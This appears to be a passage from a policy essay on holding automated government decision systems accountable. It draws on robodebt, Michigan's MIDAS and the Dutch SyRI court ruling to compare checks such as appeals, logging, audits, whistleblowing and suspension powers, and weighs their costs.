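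Progress on automation has been slower. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but on automated decisions it promised only to consider a legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Consultation on the framework ended in January 2025, and by November 2026 there was still no date for a draft. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, warned that the government risks repeating robodebt. The centre points to a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. It often underestimates their needs, and human assessors are not allowed to correct its results. A bill introduced in September by Kate Chaney, an independent MP, would require agencies to tell people about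 automated decisions, explain them, and offer a review.

### Six further checks

Robodebt shows that finding a problem and stopping it can require different powers. The table compares the usual form of six checks that could apply after an institution adopts a system.

| Check | Who triggers it | What it can reveal | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | The institution, before it acts | The evidence for one decision | Nothing by itself |
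| Appeal with the sanction suspended | The person affected | Errors in one case, and sometimes in the method | One sanction until the ruling |
| Logs kept as public records | Anyone with access to them | Patterns across cases, and who gave the instructions | Nothing by itself |
| Outside audit | An auditor or the legislature | Error rates, data and methods | Usually nothing, since auditors recommend |
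| Protected whistleblowing | An employee | Instructions and motives missing from the files | Nothing by itself |
| Power to suspend | A court, regulator or named official | Whatever the other checks bring to light | The whole system |

**Notice and reasons.** In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that automated systems often deny people notice of a decision and a real chance to challenge it. She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. An agency can use this trail to produce a letter listing the evidence the system used. The recipient also needs a way to appeal, because the letter is useful only if they can act on it.

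**Appeal with the sanction suspended.** If a payment continues during an appeal, the agency bears the cost of delay instead of the claimant, which gives the agency a reason to decide quickly. The royal commission recommended that Australia's welfare agency generally not pursue a debt while someone disputes it. However, some people will appeal just to delay the sanction. Someone receiving £30 a week who is certain to lose could collect £300 during a ten-week appeal, and the agency would then have to recover it.

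Who bears the consequences of errors is also central to *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), which compares six state and county systems at two or three points in their history. Dedyaev argues that such systems can both help and police the people they serve, but tend to drift towards policing because money saved and fraud detected are easier to count before the next budget than crises prevented. An effective appeal makes the agency bear some of the consequences of its own mistakes, and Dedyaev considers it the only built-in way to reverse the drift. The other ways come from outside the system, such as a court ruling, a legislative ban or a public scandal.

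Michigan's MIDAS system, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, shows how slow and expensive it can be to correct a system from outside the institution. One administrative decision started it, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Los Angeles County, by contrast, designed a homelessness prevention system so that the state bears the consequences of errors. Dedyaev does not present the six cases as representative, and they can show how drift happens but not how common it is.

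A log of the instructions the minister's office gave the AI might reveal his list, which an appeal would not. Forethought proposes that the US government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. Suppliers often can't keep these logs for the government because their contracts forbid them to keep any data. The logs would have to record instructions and changes to the system as well as its outputs, and be stored where the minister's staff could not edit them.

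Keeping a record doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the institution will see it. IDM's *Federal FOI Administration Fails Pro-Disclosure Test* reports that Australia's auditor examined a sample of freedom of information requests to three senior departments and found that they released documents in only 43% of cases. The departments' records were too poor to show whether advice from ministers' offices had changed any decisions. Some AI logs would contain claimants' medical and financial details, so the public could see only summaries, and an independent body would need access to the full logs.

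Forethought also suggests that software could automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. Suppose an agency's AI takes a million actions a month, of which 10 are improper. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand proper actions would send nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. An investigator who could check ten a day would need about 100 working days to get through one month's alerts. Alerts about patterns, such as a change in who gets selected, might be more useful than alerts about single actions. Whoever runs the system should not be able to choose what triggers an alert.

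An outside auditor can take a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed, and recalculate them. For robodebt, checking a few dozen payslips would have shown that averaging gave wrong answers for people with irregular work. A legal audit would have been even quicker, because the method was unlawful regardless of its error rate. The royal commission proposed a body to monitor the technical side and fairness of automated decisions. Forethought wants the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security.

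Auditors need expertise as well as access. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can require a system to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it is. Auditors also need independence. In 2017 the department running robodebt hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational problems. A firm hired for that purpose has little reason to ask whether the whole scheme is lawful, and a client that dislikes its findings can hire another firm next time.

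**Protected whistleblowing.** An employee may know something an auditor could miss, such as why the minister's office asked for certain names. Forethought proposes making it easier for national security staff to take concerns to Congress. Protection from dismissal is not enough if the report goes to someone who treats it as a personnel problem. The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* (2026) describes such a case, which did not involve AI. A whistleblower alleged that staff at the audit firm had misused confidential information to bid for audit contracts. KPMG treated the matter mainly as an employment issue and paid too little attention to whether the allegations might be true. A robodebt whistleblower would have needed to report to someone who could obtain the legal advice and publish a finding, which the compliance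 officer's supervisor could not do.

A regulator or court should be able to halt new sanctions for a short period, and the agency should be free to challenge the halt. Evidence about the system may achieve little if only the person who wants it to run can stop it. Triggering a halt automatically when many appeals succeed would be risky, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. A ruling that rejects the method itself is a better trigger than one that depends on a detail of a single case, such as a lost payslip. After the first ruling against robodebt's method, such a rule could have required the department to either appeal to a higher court or suspend the method for everyone.

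### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch system that combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government did not automatically tell people that they had been flagged, and it would not disclose how the risk model worked. Civil rights groups challenged the legislation behind SyRI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life, largely because it was not transparent or verifiable enough.

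The groups could bring their case without waiting for someone to receive a false accusation and discover its source. Their case concerned the whole system, so the government could not have ended it by correcting one file. A statute authorised SyRI, whereas robodebt failed because its method had no legal basis. If Australia's parliament had authorised income averaging, challengers could not have used the argument that won in 2019. Dutch courts can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a human rights treaty, but Australian courts cannot.

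Even so, the legislation had been in force for about five years when the court ruled. The ruling did not ban algorithmic fraud detection, and it came too late to prevent the separate scandal over childcare benefits. A court can act only when someone with enough knowledge and money brings a case. If a system is less visible than SyRI, bringing a case may first require a leaked document, an audit or a public register.

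### What these checks cost

The most common drawback is paperwork that changes nothing. Green's scheme is vulnerable to this because an agency determined to buy a tool can usually find a consultant to call it trustworthy. One sign that the process works is that it sometimes leads an agency to abandon or substantially change a project. If 200 reports in a row end in approval, either the agencies propose only good systems or the reviewers aren't really checking them.

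Delay can also harm the people the checks are meant to protect. Preliminary assessments suggest that Los Angeles County's system has substantially reduced homelessness, so a long approval process might have left some families without help. Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow AI adoption, and worries that a democracy that falls too far behind its rivals might not survive to benefit from those rules.

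Green would reserve the full process for high-stakes decisions. That is reasonable, but it would give agencies a reason to describe their systems as low-risk, so someone outside the agency should classify them. A tool that sorts incoming letters could go into use after a short notice, with a random check later, but one that can stop a family's income should need a test and approval first. The minister's travel match would pass as a routine fraud check unless approval also covered how the office chooses whom to check.

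Independent auditors are expensive, and private ones have to find clients. Federal contracts provided 9.5% of KPMG Australia's revenue in the 2026 financial year, and a review of the firm found a long-standing emphasis on financial returns and a reluctance to challenge senior staff. Public auditors don't need to win clients, but a government that dislikes their reports can cut their budgets or appoint someone less critical. Having the legislature pay them for fixed terms would make this harder, but they would still be weak when the same party controls the legislature and the agencies they audit.
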